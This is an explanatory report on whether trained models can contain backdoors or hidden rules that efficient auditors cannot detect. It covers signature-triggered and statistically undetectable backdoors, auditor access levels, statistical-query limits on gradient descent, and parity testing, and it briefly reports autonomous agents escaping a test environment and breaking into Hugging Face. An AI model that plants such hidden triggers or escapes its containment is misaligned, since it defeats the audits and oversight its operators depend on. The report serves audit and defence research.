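# Can models learn structure that no efficient method can detect from the outside?

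## What would undetectable structure in a model be?

A machine learning model is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, its weights. A training procedure, rather than a programmer, sets these numbers, starting from random values and adjusting them until the program's outputs fit a set of examples. Anyone who has the finished model can run it and read the weights, but the weights come without documentation, and the model may contain a rule, a trigger, an objective or a capability that its examiners don't know about. Cryptographers and learning theorists ask when an examiner with realistic resources can find such structure, and when none can. Companies and governments face this question in practice whenever they audit an AI system before relying on it.

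### The learner and the auditor

The learner is the training procedure, which turns data and random numbers into a model. It is usually gradient descent on a neural network, which repeatedly measures the model's error on some examples and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. The examples come from the training distribution, a fixed source of inputs and labels that the learner can access only through samples. The auditor is an algorithm or a team that examines the finished model and tries to tell whether it contains some hidden structure.

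*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that pays an outside firm to train a classifier for loan applications. The bank can check the classifier's accuracy by running it on applications that the firm has not seen. But a dishonest firm could build in a backdoor, a change that makes the classifier behave differently when an input contains a certain pattern, called a trigger, and normally otherwise. The trigger might be a pattern in the last digits of the requested amount, which the firm could sell to applicants who want a sure approval. The bank's accuracy check would not reveal the backdoor. Ordinary training might also leave behind hidden rules that nobody intended.

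What the auditor can find depends on what it may see. With black-box access, the auditor may only choose inputs and see outputs. White-box access adds the architecture and every weight. Training access adds the training data, the random numbers the learner used, or a record of the training run. Writers on auditing define these levels slightly differently. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) includes a grey-box level between the first two, at which evaluators see some internal quantities and may train the model further on their own data. In *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026), the closest term to training access is "outside-the-box" access, which also includes code, documents and the developer's internal test results.

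### When two kinds of model look alike

Theorists call an algorithm efficient if its running time grows at most polynomially with the size of its input or of the model. For an input of 100 bits, an algorithm that takes n³ steps needs a million steps. One that takes 2ⁿ steps needs about 10³⁰, which would take some 40,000 years on a machine doing a billion billion steps a second. The definition is a convention, and it includes some algorithms that are impractical. An algorithm that takes n²⁰ steps counts as efficient, but at n = 100 it would need 10⁴⁰ steps, more than any computer could finish.

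An auditor's test either flags a model as tampered or does not. Its advantage is the gap between how often it flags tampered models and how often it flags clean ones. For example, a toy model might have a single weight, which can be −1, 0 or 1. Clean training produces these values with probabilities 0.25, 0.50 and 0.25, and tampered training with probabilities 0.30, 0.40 and 0.30. An auditor who flags every model whose weight is not zero flags 60% of the tampered models and 50% of the clean ones, so the test has an advantage of 0.10. If half of all models are tampered, this auditor is right 55% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

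No other rule does better. The best possible advantage equals the total variation distance between the two distributions, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability. Here that is ½ × (0.05 + 0.10 + 0.05) = 0.10. When this distance is small, the two distributions are statistically indistinguishable, and no amount of computing helps an auditor with only one model. An auditor with a few hundred independently trained models from the same source could combine the evidence and reach a fairly confident verdict. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) describes backdoors that meet this standard for one class of networks. The tampering shifts the distribution of models by a distance of order √(m/n), up to logarithmic factors, where n is the length of the input and m is the number of values the first layer outputs. With a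 million inputs and m = 100, √(m/n) is 0.01.

Computational indistinguishability is a weaker requirement. It allows two distributions to be far apart, as long as every efficient test has only a negligible advantage in distinguishing them. An advantage is negligible if it eventually falls below every inverse polynomial, such as 1/n or 1/n², as n grows.

Such pairs of distributions exist if one-way functions exist. A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to invert. Given its output for a random input, no efficient algorithm can find any input that produces that output, except with negligible probability. Multiplying two large primes is the textbook candidate. Cryptographers can use any one-way function to build a generator that stretches, say, 100 random bits into 200 bits that no efficient test can distinguish from random ones. An auditor with unlimited time could run the generator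 on all 2¹⁰⁰ starting values and recognise its outputs almost without error, since they make up a tiny fraction of the 2²⁰⁰ possible strings, but an efficient auditor could do little better than guess. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, and Quanta Magazine notes that secure cryptography would be impossible without them. Researchers trust the candidates because attempts to break them have failed, but attacks sometimes succeed. In a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) reported mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, though not in the post-quantum standards issued by the US standards institute NIST.

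### A parity of ten secret bits

In 1984 Leslie Valiant introduced a standard for learning that theorists now call "probably approximately correct", or PAC, learning. Under the usual definition, given in *Statistical Queries and Statistical Algorithms* (Reyzin, 2020), a class of functions is efficiently PAC learnable if one algorithm works for every function in the class, every distribution of inputs, and every choice of two small numbers ε and δ. From random labelled examples, the algorithm must produce, with probability at least 1 − δ, a hypothesis that errs on at most a fraction ε of inputs. The number of examples and the running time may grow only polynomially in 1/ε, 1/δ and the sizes of the input and the function. If the inputs are uniformly random 100-bit strings and ε is 1%, a successful learner may still be wrong on more than 10²⁸ of them.

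The running example in this report is a network that reads strings of 100 bits. Someone has secretly picked ten positions, and the correct label of a string is 1 if an odd number of those positions hold a 1, and 0 otherwise. This kind of rule is called a sparse parity. The learner sees random strings with their labels and trains the network to predict the labels of new strings. Flipping any one of the ten secret bits changes the label, while flipping any of the other 90 has no effect. Someone who predicted labels from only some of the ten positions, even nine of them, would do no better than chance.

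There are about 17 trillion ways to choose the ten secret positions of a parity from a string of 100 bits. Some methods can't find the right ones efficiently, but parities are PAC learnable. Each labelled string gives one linear equation, modulo 2, about which positions are secret. With 110 random strings, the equations have a single solution about 99.9% of the time, and Gaussian elimination, the schoolbook method for linear equations, finds it quickly. Gradient descent may not find it, because it works from averages over the data, a restriction that the theory of statistical queries makes precise. A large computer could try all 17 trillion choices, so hardness claims concern what happens as the string length and the number of secret bits grow together.

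### Hidden in the data, or hidden in the model

If each label is flipped at random with probability 10%, Gaussian elimination fails, because the chance that 110 equations are all correct is about one in 100,000, and a few false equations ruin the solution. For parities over any number of bits, the best general algorithm that Reyzin reports takes time 2 to the power of order n/log n, and researchers widely believe that no efficient algorithm exists. The structure here is hidden in data, and the examiner tries to tell whether a list of noisy examples contains a pattern.

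A secret parity that is infeasible to find from noisy data can be easy to find from a network that has learned it, because an auditor can run the network on inputs of its own choosing. The auditor can feed it any string, flip the 100 positions one at a time, and note which flips change the output. This takes 101 queries and reveals all ten secret positions. If the network occasionally errs, the auditor can correct for this by repeating the procedure on several random strings and taking a majority vote.

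A model can also contain a backdoor that leaves no trace in its training data. Goldwasser and colleagues describe a trainer who runs the client's prescribed algorithm on the client's data and tampers only with the random numbers. So a hardness result about data does not by itself show that a model can contain undetectable structure. That requires a further argument that the hard problem carries over to the weights.

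### Telling, finding and flagging

"Detecting a backdoor" can mean several things. The bank may want to know whether its classifier contains a backdoor. It may want to find the backdoor, either by recovering the secret or by producing an input that triggers it. Or it may only want to flag an application that triggers the backdoor when one arrives.

These jobs differ in difficulty in one construction by Goldwasser and colleagues, which relies on digital signatures. A secret key produces a signature for a message, and a public key lets anyone check it. The backdoored classifier checks every input for a valid signature and, if it finds one, gives the answer specified in the input. Someone who reads the weights may well notice the checking machinery, and so can tell that something is there. Producing an input that passes the check is infeasible without the secret key. But a reader who has located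 the machinery can easily flag triggered inputs by running the same check on each incoming application.

An auditor can also find the inputs a backdoor exploits and still be unable to tell whether the network was tampered with. The backdoor of Bogdanov and colleagues lets its owner produce pairs of different inputs that the network maps to almost the same output. An auditor with unlimited time could find such pairs by exhaustive search, but honestly trained networks of the same kind have them too, so finding them would be almost no evidence of tampering.

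In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) study only whether a defender can flag the input that triggers a backdoor, because telling whether a function has a backdoor is already known to be infeasible in some cases. In their game, the defender receives either the original function with a random input or a backdoored function with its trigger, and must say which. The attacker has to make the backdoor work for a trigger drawn at random after the original function is fixed. Otherwise, the attacker could swap the roles of the two functions, and the defender could not know which was normal.

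### What the auditor lacks

The most direct way for a trainer to hide structure is to choose a secret first and build the model around it. This is often easy, while an auditor must work backwards from the model. The trainer doesn't need to be smarter or faster than the auditor, because the advantage comes from choosing the secret first. For example, Bogdanov and colleagues pick a random string of plus and minus ones, then draw first-layer weights that nearly cancel when multiplied by the string's entries and added up. Drawing such weights takes little time, but recovering a string with that property from the weights alone is infeasible under standard cryptographic assumptions.

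A detector may also fail simply because it has too little access to the model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside checks on leading AI developers, says that independent assessors often lack the access they need to judge risk. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, describe the only outside investigation after autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices on seven questions agreed in advance, and they could not query the main model involved. More data or computing power can sometimes make up for missing access. In Goyal, Cen and Ho's experiments on small classifiers, data and compute mattered more than access for estimating how differently a model treats two groups, but access was decisive for catching a developer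 who passes off the model's response to one input as its response to another.

An auditor who tests random inputs is unlikely to find behavior that occurs only on very rare ones. Suppose a variant of the parity network gives wrong answers only when forty specific positions hold one specific pattern. A random string matches that pattern about once in a trillion tries, so a million random tests would have roughly a one-in-a-million chance of hitting it. Someone who knows the pattern can write it into a string immediately.

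Even an auditor who sees every weight can be limited by computing power. Christiano and colleagues show that, for programs of moderate size, a defender with unlimited time could flag sufficiently rare random triggers, but that under cryptographic assumptions no polynomial-time defender can do so in general. The bank also faces a more practical limit. It hired the firm because it lacked the computers and expertise to train a classifier, and it probably still lacks them at the time of the audit.

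The last handicap is not knowing what to look for, which may matter most for hidden objectives. An auditor who is told which ten positions to suspect can quickly test whether the network computes their parity by comparing its outputs with that parity on a few dozen random strings. Without that information, the auditor needs a single test that works for whatever secret the trainer chose. Flipping bits one at a time works for parities, but it could easily miss the forty-bit trigger. Tests built from known cases have a similar weakness. Goyal and colleagues trained small networks to recognise lies in the replies of four language models. On kinds of lie absent from the training examples, deeper access to the model did not always help, though more compute did.

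### Undetectable by whom, and compared with what

"Undetectable" always means undetectable relative to a class of tests, a level of access and a clean comparison model. An efficient auditor who can only send queries cannot detect the signature backdoor, but one who reads the weights may find it easily. Efficient tests cannot distinguish the output of a good pseudorandom generator from random data, but a slower test can.

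The clean model is the easiest of these terms to overlook. Formal definitions compare the tampered model with what a specified honest training procedure would have produced, so a strange enough honest procedure makes a backdoor easier to hide. Bogdanov and colleagues raise this objection to an earlier construction that hides backdoors with obfuscation, which rewrites a program so that its code reveals no more than necessary about how it works. In that construction, the honestly trained networks must also contain obfuscated circuits. An auditor who found an obfuscated circuit in an ordinary image classifier would have good reason to be suspicious, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that such a backdoor would go unnoticed there.

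## What can gradient descent learn?

At each step, gradient descent computes how the error would change if each weight moved slightly, averaged over a batch of examples. These averages, one per weight, make up the gradient. Gaussian elimination combines individual examples exactly, and an average over many examples keeps very little of the information that elimination needs. This matters for auditing because any limit on what gradient descent can learn also limits what honest training can leave in a model.

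### Statistical queries

Michael Kearns formalised learning from averages in 1998 as the statistical query, or SQ, model. In this model, the learner chooses a function q of an input and its label, with values between −1 and 1, and a tolerance τ. An oracle then returns any number within τ of the true average of q over the data, possibly the least helpful one. For instance, the learner might query how often the label agrees with the third bit of the input. It never sees individual examples. Reyzin calls an SQ learner efficient if it makes polynomially many queries, each computable in polynomial time, and never needs a tolerance below one over some polynomial.

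The tolerance represents sampling error. An average over m random examples typically differs from the true average by about 1/√m, so estimating it to within 0.001 takes roughly a million examples. A learner with enough examples can therefore simulate the oracle, so every efficiently SQ learnable class is also efficiently PAC learnable.

Kearns wanted algorithms that tolerate noise, and he showed that any SQ learner can be adapted to work when some labels are wrong. Random flips shift every average by an amount that the learner can calculate and undo. If noise flips 10% of the labels, a true correlation of 0.5 shows up as 0.4, and dividing by 0.8 restores it. Gaussian elimination has no similar way to correct for wrong labels.

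### Why averages reveal so little about a parity

If we write each bit as +1 or −1, a parity is the product of its secret bits. Any two different parities are uncorrelated on random inputs, even if they share nine of their ten bits. When we multiply them, each shared bit squares to 1 and drops out. The product of the remaining bits is equally likely to be +1 or −1, so it averages 0.

Because the label y is either +1 or −1, any query q(x, y) can be written as a(x) + b(x)·y, where a(x) is the average of q(x, 1) and q(x, −1), and b(x) is half their difference. The average of a(x) doesn't depend on the secret, so the query can provide information about the secret only through the correlation between b and the secret parity.

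Because the parities are uncorrelated with each other, the squares of b's correlations with them add up to at most 1. So at most 1/τ² parities can have a correlation with b larger than τ. If the secret is any other parity, the oracle may answer with the average of a(x), which doesn't help the learner distinguish between those parities. One query therefore rules out at most 1/τ² parities.

With a tolerance of 0.001, each query rules out at most a million of the 17 trillion candidates for the ten-bit parity. A learner that must always find the secret therefore needs over 17 million queries. If the secret is chosen at random, a learner that stops after one million queries has at most a 6% chance of having received an informative answer.

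The examples determine the answer much sooner. Each label supplies at most one bit, and 2⁴⁴ is about 1.8 × 10¹³, roughly the number of candidates, so it takes about 44 examples to single one out. With ten more, the expected number of wrong candidates that still fit falls to about 0.001. Gaussian elimination needs slightly more than 100 noiseless examples because it doesn't use the fact that only ten bits matter.

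A finer tolerance doesn't avoid the problem, because halving τ quadruples both the number of candidates a query can rule out and the number of examples needed to answer it. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) expresses this trade-off as an inequality. T queries of tolerance τ can find a parity of k bits out of n only if T/τ² is at least of order nᵏ, which is about the amount of computation needed to try every candidate.

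The argument extends to other classes through their SQ dimension, the largest number d such that the class contains d functions whose pairwise correlations are all at most 1/d in size. In Reyzin's version, a learner with tolerance τ needs at least (dτ² − 1)/2 queries. Parities over any subset of n bits have dimension 2ⁿ. Decision trees with n nodes can encode every parity of about log n bits, so their dimension also grows faster than any polynomial. Researchers have also proved SQ bounds for problems outside classification, such as finding a planted clique in a random graph.

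*Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories* (2026) uses the SQ dimension to derive a requirement on the network itself. Many neurons in a wide network may compute almost the same function, so the number of neurons can overstate the variety of functions available to the learner. The paper measures this variety as an "effective width" and proves, for one class of gradient learners, that the effective width needed at the start of training to learn a sparse parity grows with the number of candidate parities.

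A gradient over a million weights contains the answers to a million queries, so a network that size would reach the bound of 17 million queries in 17 steps. The bound alone therefore doesn't rule out learning with ten secret bits. But the bound grows quickly with the number of secret bits. With 20 secret bits out of 100, there are about 5 × 10²⁰ candidates, and the same network at the same tolerance would need at least 500 million steps.

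Second, the bound applies only to a learner that must cope with every possible secret. A learner that always outputs the parity of all 100 bits gets that particular parity right without any training. In practice gradient descent fails on this parity too, and the SQ bound does not explain why. *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks* (Shoshani and Shamir, 2025) explains the failure for networks with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons, which output the weighted sum of their inputs when it is positive and 0 otherwise. It proves that gradient descent with small perturbations, applied to these networks, learns nothing meaningful about any fixed parity above a certain size.

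### Batch size and precision

Whether the SQ bound applies to actual training depends on how much information about each example remains in the averaged gradient. Abbe, Kamath and colleagues (2021) worked out when the bound applies to stochastic gradient descent (SGD) in *On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning*. SGD, the usual variant of gradient descent, estimates the gradient from a random batch of examples at each step. In their model, each batch contains b fresh examples, and the computer rounds every entry of the gradient to a multiple of ρ, the precision.

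"On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning" proves that what SGD can learn depends on the batch size b and the gradient precision ρ. If bρ is below 1/8, SGD on a suitable network can simulate any algorithm that learns from examples, including Gaussian elimination, in a polynomial number of steps. If bρ² is well above log n, SGD is no stronger than a statistical query (SQ) learner with tolerance ρ/8. In every case, SGD on a suitable network can learn at least whatever a given SQ learner can, if the precision is fine enough for that learner's tolerance.

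If the precision is 2⁻¹⁰, or roughly 0.001, batches of up to 127 examples allow the full simulation. For inputs of 100 bits, log(n)/ρ² is about 4.8 million, and only batches well above that size reduce SGD to statistical queries. A batch of a few thousand examples lies between the two thresholds, where the power of SGD is an open question. With a number format that has 20 bits of precision instead of ten, the lower threshold rises from 128 to about 131,000.

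Small batches help because the learner can recover individual examples from their averages. In a batch of 100 examples, the share that satisfies some condition is always a multiple of 1/100. If the error in this average is less than 1/200, rounding to the nearest multiple gives the exact count. The learner can then count the examples that begin with 1, then those that begin with 10, and so on, drawing a new batch each time, until exactly one example in the batch has the chosen beginning. Counts over that same batch then give the example's remaining bits and its label. After collecting 110 examples this way, the learner can run Gaussian elimination inside the network.

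The networks that do this are synthetic: their starting weights already encode the algorithm to be simulated, and the gradient steps mainly feed it data. Abbe and colleagues write that the construction "doesn't look anything like deep learning in current practice". Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no single network of this kind can efficiently learn every efficiently computable function.

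A trainer who controls both the architecture and the starting weights can make gradient descent learn a parity of any size. Knowing that a developer used gradient descent therefore gives an auditor little assurance unless the architecture and starting weights were also ordinary.

### Small parities in ordinary networks

In 2022, Barak and colleagues tested more ordinary networks. They trained two-layer networks with 10, 100 or 1,000 hidden neurons, single neurons with oscillating activation functions, small Transformers (the architecture behind most language models), and "PolyNets", which multiply several linear functions of the input. The inputs had 10, 20 or 30 bits, of which two, three or four were secret. For nearly every combination of architecture, batch size, loss function and distribution of starting weights, there was at least one learning rate at which at least five of 25 runs reached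 perfect test accuracy within 100,000 steps. The Transformers and the narrowest two-layer networks did this reliably only with batches of 16 or more.

The number of steps grew as a power of n, with an exponent roughly proportional to k, which is close to the SQ limit. In most runs the loss stayed flat for a long time, with accuracy no better than guessing, and then suddenly dropped.

Experiments by Barak and colleagues suggest that this is not a random search, although it looks like one that finally gets lucky. A random search would sometimes succeed early, but they saw no early successes in a million runs. The time to success depended mainly on the network's starting weights and much less on which examples it received. Making the network wider also brought diminishing returns, whereas a random search should have kept getting faster with more neurons searching in parallel.

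Their explanation is that, from the first step, the gradient contains a little information about which bits are in the secret. In a simple example, a single ReLU neuron reads five bits, its weights all start at 1, and the label is the parity of the first two bits. If training rewards correlation between the neuron's output and the label, and the learner averages over all inputs, the first step raises the weights on those two bits by 3/16 of the learning rate and lowers the other three weights by 1/16 of it. A single neuron of this kind cannot compute the parity, but its gradient shows which bits the parity depends on.

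The trace gets weaker as the problem grows. For this starting point, the gap between the secret weights and the others shrinks like n^(−(k−1)/2), so the learner has to average about nᵏ⁻¹ examples to detect it. With 30 bits, four of them secret, that is 27,000 examples. With 100 bits, ten of them secret, it is 10¹⁸. The success of these experiments therefore gives no reason to expect an ordinary network to learn the ten-bit parity. Barak and colleagues also found that the number of steps grew faster on larger inputs than the small cases suggested. Their proof for standard two-layer networks needs specially chosen starting weights and very large batches, while the experiments often worked with one example per step.

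The weights changed steadily during the flat phase. Barak and colleagues tracked the largest change in any weight since the start of training, and it rose while the loss stayed flat. This measure also distinguished training on a parity from training on pure noise. Until shortly before the network learned the parity, someone watching only loss and accuracy would have concluded that it was learning nothing. An auditor needs training access to have a record of the weights. In this case, that record would have given earlier warning, even if the auditor didn't know which bits to suspect.

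A network that learns a parity has to develop new internal features, meaning combinations of the inputs that suit the task. Barak and colleagues show that a linear predictor over a modest number of features fixed in advance cannot fit all sparse parities well. *A Distribution-Free Separation Between Learned and Fixed Features* (Barzilai, 2026) proves an advantage for learned features that holds under every distribution of inputs. The rules in that proof are true if at least one of m conditions holds, and each condition requires certain bits in its own block of m² bits to have certain values. A two-layer ReLU network learns these rules, for a fixed error rate, in time about 2 to the power m^(2/3), up to logarithmic factors in the exponent. A linear predictor would need a number of fixed features exponential in m. The network's training time and the predictor's number of features both grow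 faster than any polynomial in m, so the proof shows an advantage over fixed features but does not show that the rules are easy to learn.

### Flat regions and random walks

Parities can be hard for gradient descent even when there is no poor local minimum to get stuck in, meaning a point where every small change makes the error worse. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2026) shows this for tree tensor networks, which combine their inputs in a tree of simple multiplicative maps and can represent every parity. In these networks, every local minimum whose weights are as small as possible for the function they compute is a global minimum, and from any other imperfect point there is a path to lower error that never goes uphill. But the error is extremely flat around one half-learned solution for parity. With 100 bits, moving a distance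 r away from that solution reduces the error by no more than about r⁵⁰, up to a constant factor, so the gradient there is close to useless.

*Limitations of SGD for Multi-Index Models Beyond Statistical Queries* (Barzilai and Shamir, 2026) analyses the same kind of flatness for standard SGD. It avoids the statistical query (SQ) oracle because the oracle is too pessimistic a model of real training. The oracle's errors can be the most damaging ones possible, while SGD's errors come from the random choice of examples and average out to zero.

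This difference can matter a lot. Suppose the label simply copies one of a million input bits. About 20 examples carry enough information to identify the bit, and SGD on a suitable small network finds it in a number of steps proportional to the logarithm of a million. The obvious statistical query is for the label's correlation with all the bits at once, scaled so that the whole list has length at most 1. The correct bit's entry then differs from the others by only 0.001, so an oracle with tolerance 0.1 can erase the difference. Barzilai and Shamir's bound implies that an SQ learner with that tolerance needs at least 5,000 queries. In a real sample, the random errors are spread over all million entries, so the correct one still stands out.

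Their own argument compares training to a random walk. Imagine a single neuron with weight vector w and d random Gaussian inputs, and a label that depends on the input x only through its component along one secret direction u. Each SGD step adds some multiple of the current input to the weights, so after T steps

w_T = w₀ − η(a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + … + a_T x_T),

where η is the learning rate and aₜ measures how strongly the error reacts to the neuron's weighted sum on example t. If the numbers aₜ were constants, w would wander at random with no preferred direction. The cosine of its angle with u would stay around 1/√d, which is 0.01 for 10,000 inputs.

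In real training, aₜ depends on the current example and on everything that came before, and learning is possible only because of this dependence. Barzilai and Shamir prove that the weights still behave much like the random walk if two conditions hold. The average gradient must be small whenever w is poorly aligned with u, and a few rare, huge steps must not dominate the rest. They measure the second condition with a "gradient condition number", the ratio of the largest possible squared gradient to a typical one. Under these conditions, w stays poorly aligned with u because the signal is weak compared with the noise from individual examples.

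A rough calculation shows how long this lasts. Suppose the useful part of each step has size rᵏ⁻¹ at alignment r, for some whole number k. At the starting alignment of 1/√d, this is d^(−(k−1)/2). Over T steps, the useful parts add up to T × d^(−(k−1)/2), while the noise along the secret direction grows like √T. The useful parts therefore exceed the noise only after about dᵏ⁻¹ steps.

### The information exponent

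The number k in this calculation is the target function's information exponent, which is the lowest nonzero degree whose Hermite polynomial correlates with the target. Hermite polynomials play the same role for Gaussian inputs as parities do for random bits. There is one for each degree, and any two are uncorrelated. Those of degrees 1, 2 and 3 are t, t² − 1 and t³ − 3t. If the label depends on several directions, the definition uses Hermite polynomials of several variables.

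*Improved high-dimensional estimation with Langevin dynamics and stochastic weight averaging* (2026) gives examples for labels that depend on one direction. A linear function and a ReLU have exponent 1, |t| and t² have exponent 2, and t²e^(−t²) has exponent 4. The last function is symmetric, so it has no correlation with t or t³ − 3t, and its correlation with t² − 1 happens to be zero.

Barzilai and Shamir prove that standard SGD needs at least about d^max(k−1, 1) examples, up to constant and logarithmic factors. For the function t²e^(−t²) with d = 1,000 inputs, that is on the order of a billion examples, even though the learner is essentially looking for a single direction described by 1,000 numbers. Earlier work had found the same rate for versions of SGD that keep the weights on a sphere and take very small steps. Most functions have an exponent k of 1 or 2, so their bound is only about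 d. The hard targets are exceptions in which all the simpler correlations are zero.

Parities are among these exceptions, because a parity of k bits has no correlation with any polynomial of degree below k. The closest case that Barzilai and Shamir treat is a product of p smooth functions, each depending on its own secret direction and averaging to zero. Its exponent is p, so SGD needs about dᵖ⁻¹ examples, the same form as the nᵏ⁻¹ in the analysis by Barak and colleagues. But the bound describes what happens as d grows, and it is weak at small sizes because the full statement divides d by both p and the exponent before raising it to the power. With 100 inputs and ten directions, 100/(10 × 10) is 1, so the bound becomes trivial.

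Another of their theorems concerns the function sin(u·x), where u has length √d. Its exponent is 1, but it oscillates so fast that its gradients are exponentially small. On a two-layer network with a small learning rate, SGD makes essentially no progress on this function for at least exp(d^(1/3)) steps once d is large enough. This holds even if the network's neurons are sine functions, so that one neuron could represent the target perfectly. The expression is only about 22,000 at d = 1,000, but it exceeds 10⁴³ at d = 1,000,000.

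These theorems assume one example per step, Gaussian inputs, and a loss that rewards correlation. Barzilai and Shamir expect the bounds on the number of examples to carry over to larger batches. They prove that the gradient condition number stays moderate for two-layer networks in the single-direction case, but they have to assume this for deeper networks. The condition number does not stay moderate in the synthetic networks that learn parities by simulating Gaussian elimination, so those networks do not contradict the theorems.

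### Getting around the exponent

The information exponent limits one way of training, and small changes to the training can avoid that limit. The simplest change is to transform the labels first. For example, the target t³ − 3t has exponent 3, and according to *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026), SGD that uses each example once needs about d² examples for such a target. But t³ − 3t is greater than 2 exactly when t is greater than 2. If the learner replaces each label with whether it is above 2, the new target correlates directly with t and has exponent 1.

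The generative exponent is the lowest exponent that any such transformation can reach. For polynomials, it is 2 for even ones and 1 for all others, regardless of degree.

A learner can get a similar benefit by using its examples more than once. *Full-Batch Gradient Descent Outperforms One-Pass SGD* (2026) notes that processing each example twice has an effect like transforming the labels, and so lowers the exponent. The paper also finds that reusing data helps even for a target whose exponent cannot fall below 2. One-pass SGD needs about d log d examples for this target, and full-batch gradient descent needs fewer.

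*Can Neural Networks Achieve Optimal Computational-statistical Tradeoff?* (2026) goes further with a modified gradient method that perturbs the weights. If the generative exponent s is at least 2, the method needs about d^(s/2) examples, which matches the SQ lower bound. If only m of the inputs matter, and m is well below √d, about mˢ examples are enough. The bound for standard SGD still holds, but the newer results show that gradient-based training can often do much better with modest changes.

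Transforming the labels does not help with a parity, however, because its label takes only two values. Any function of a two-valued label is a rescaled and shifted copy of it, so the exponent stays the same. Reusing data can still reduce the number of examples needed. Barak and colleagues trained networks on fixed sets of far fewer than nᵏ examples and found that the networks first memorised the training set and only much later learned the parity, a delay known as grokking. The search for the secret still took many steps.

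Barzilai writes in his 2026 paper that researchers strongly believe networks used in practice cannot learn parities efficiently when trained by standard gradient methods. That belief has no general proof, and it concerns uniformly random inputs. Gradient descent can learn a parity quickly if the data distribution leaks information about the secret bits, as Amit Daniely and Eran Malach proved in 2020. An auditor can find a ten-bit parity in an ordinary network using queries alone. Finding one is some reason to suspect deliberate tampering, but the auditor should first check whether the training data leaked information about the bits.

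## Can an auditor relearn what the model learned?

An auditor needs only 101 queries to find the ten secret positions in a network that has learned the parity, while a learner that works from averages over data may need millions. The auditor needs fewer because it can choose its inputs and compare the labels of two strings that differ in exactly one position. Two random strings differ in about 50 positions, so comparing their labels reveals little about any one position. More generally, an auditor can use any model as a source of labelled examples and try to relearn whatever the model learned.

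### Reading a parity out of a faulty network

Trained networks make mistakes. Suppose the network mislabels 5% of all strings, in a pattern the auditor doesn't know. To decide whether position 7 is secret, the auditor runs the network on a random string, flips position 7 and runs it again. Each of the two strings is uniformly random on its own, so each has a 5% chance of being mislabeled, and the comparison misleads the auditor at most 10% of the time. More generally, *Analysis of Boolean Functions* (2012) proves that if a function disagrees with a parity on a fraction ε of inputs, a simple procedure recovers the parity's value at any chosen input with probability at least 1 − 2ε, even if the function is wrong at that input.

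With a majority vote over 21 random strings, the auditor has roughly a one in 700,000 chance of being wrong about a given position, so the chance of any mistake among the 100 positions is below 0.02%. The whole procedure takes 21 × 101 = 2,121 queries.

The vote can fail once the network errs on a quarter of all strings, because each comparison may then be no better than a coin flip. The secret may also not be unique at that point. Two different parities disagree on half of all strings, so a function can differ from each of them on only a quarter of the strings. *Local Correction of Linear Functions over the Boolean Cube* (Amireddy, Behera and colleagues, 2024) shows that correction up to nearly this limit also works for linear functions over other number systems, with slightly more than log n queries.

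Beyond the limit, an auditor can still get a short list of candidates. Oded Goldreich and Leonid Levin published an algorithm for this in 1989. *Cubic Goldreich-Levin* (2022) describes it as decoding a corrupted codeword through queries. If the network is right on only 55% of strings, its correlation with the secret parity is 0.1. The squares of its correlations with all parities add up to at most 1, so at most 100 parities can have a correlation that high, and the secret is one of them.

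"Hard to learn from data" and "hard to detect in a model" are therefore different properties.

### Testing without learning

An auditor may not need to learn the whole function. *Property Testing and Its Connection to Learning and Approximation* (Goldreich, Goldwasser and Ron, 1998) compares learning a function with testing whether it belongs to a given class. A property tester must, with high probability, accept every function in the class and reject every function that differs from every member of the class on more than a fraction ε of inputs. Testing is easier than learning in that the tester doesn't have to output a hypothesis, but harder in that it can't assume the function belongs to the class, as a learner may.

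A learner that always outputs a hypothesis from the class can serve as a tester. The auditor learns a hypothesis to accuracy ε/2, measures how often it disagrees with the function on fresh examples, and accepts if the rate is below 3ε/4. This method no longer works if the learner may output hypotheses from outside the class. Goldreich and colleagues show that some classes are easy to learn with such hypotheses but infeasible to test, assuming that NP-complete problems have no efficient randomised algorithms.

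Parities are easier to test than to learn. Learning an unknown parity of n bits takes at least n queries, since each answer supplies one linear equation. To test whether a function is close to some parity, the auditor picks two random strings x and y, adds them bit by bit modulo 2, and checks whether the label of the sum equals the sum of the labels modulo 2. A function that differs from every parity on more than 5% of strings fails this check more than 5% of the time. Ninety checks, or 270 queries, therefore detect such a function with 99% probability for any n.

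Goldreich and colleagues also describe functions that an auditor can test but cannot efficiently learn. Each function inverts a one-way permutation and outputs the permutation's public description along with the answer. Under a cryptographic assumption, no efficient learner can learn to invert the permutation from random examples. But an auditor can apply the permutation to each answer and check whether it gives back the input.

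Other researchers asked how many queries it takes to test whether a function depends on at most k of its inputs. Such a function is called a k-junta, and the ten-bit parity is a 10-junta. The testers in *Distribution-free Junta Testing* (2018) reject a function only after finding k + 1 separate blocks of positions that affect the output, along with a pair of inputs that proves each block's effect. *Tolerant Quantum Junta Testing* (2024) traces how the number of queries fell for uniformly random inputs. Fischer and co-workers needed k² queries in 2004, up to logarithmic factors. Blais reduced this to order k log k + k/ε in 2009, and Sağlam proved in 2018 that order k log k queries are necessary. None of these query counts depends on the length of the input.

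The auditor can also find the positions that matter with few queries. If two strings get different labels, the auditor can change half of the differing positions in one string to match the other, then query the result. The new string's label will differ from that of one of the two originals, and the auditor keeps that pair. Repeating this isolates one relevant position among a million in about 20 queries. For a ten-bit parity on million-bit strings, the auditor needs a little over 200 queries to find all the secret positions, instead of a million and one.

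These testers ignore disagreements on less than a fraction ε of inputs. A backdoor may affect only one input in a trillion, so a tester with any computationally feasible ε will accept the backdoored function as if it were clean.

### A game between attacker and defender

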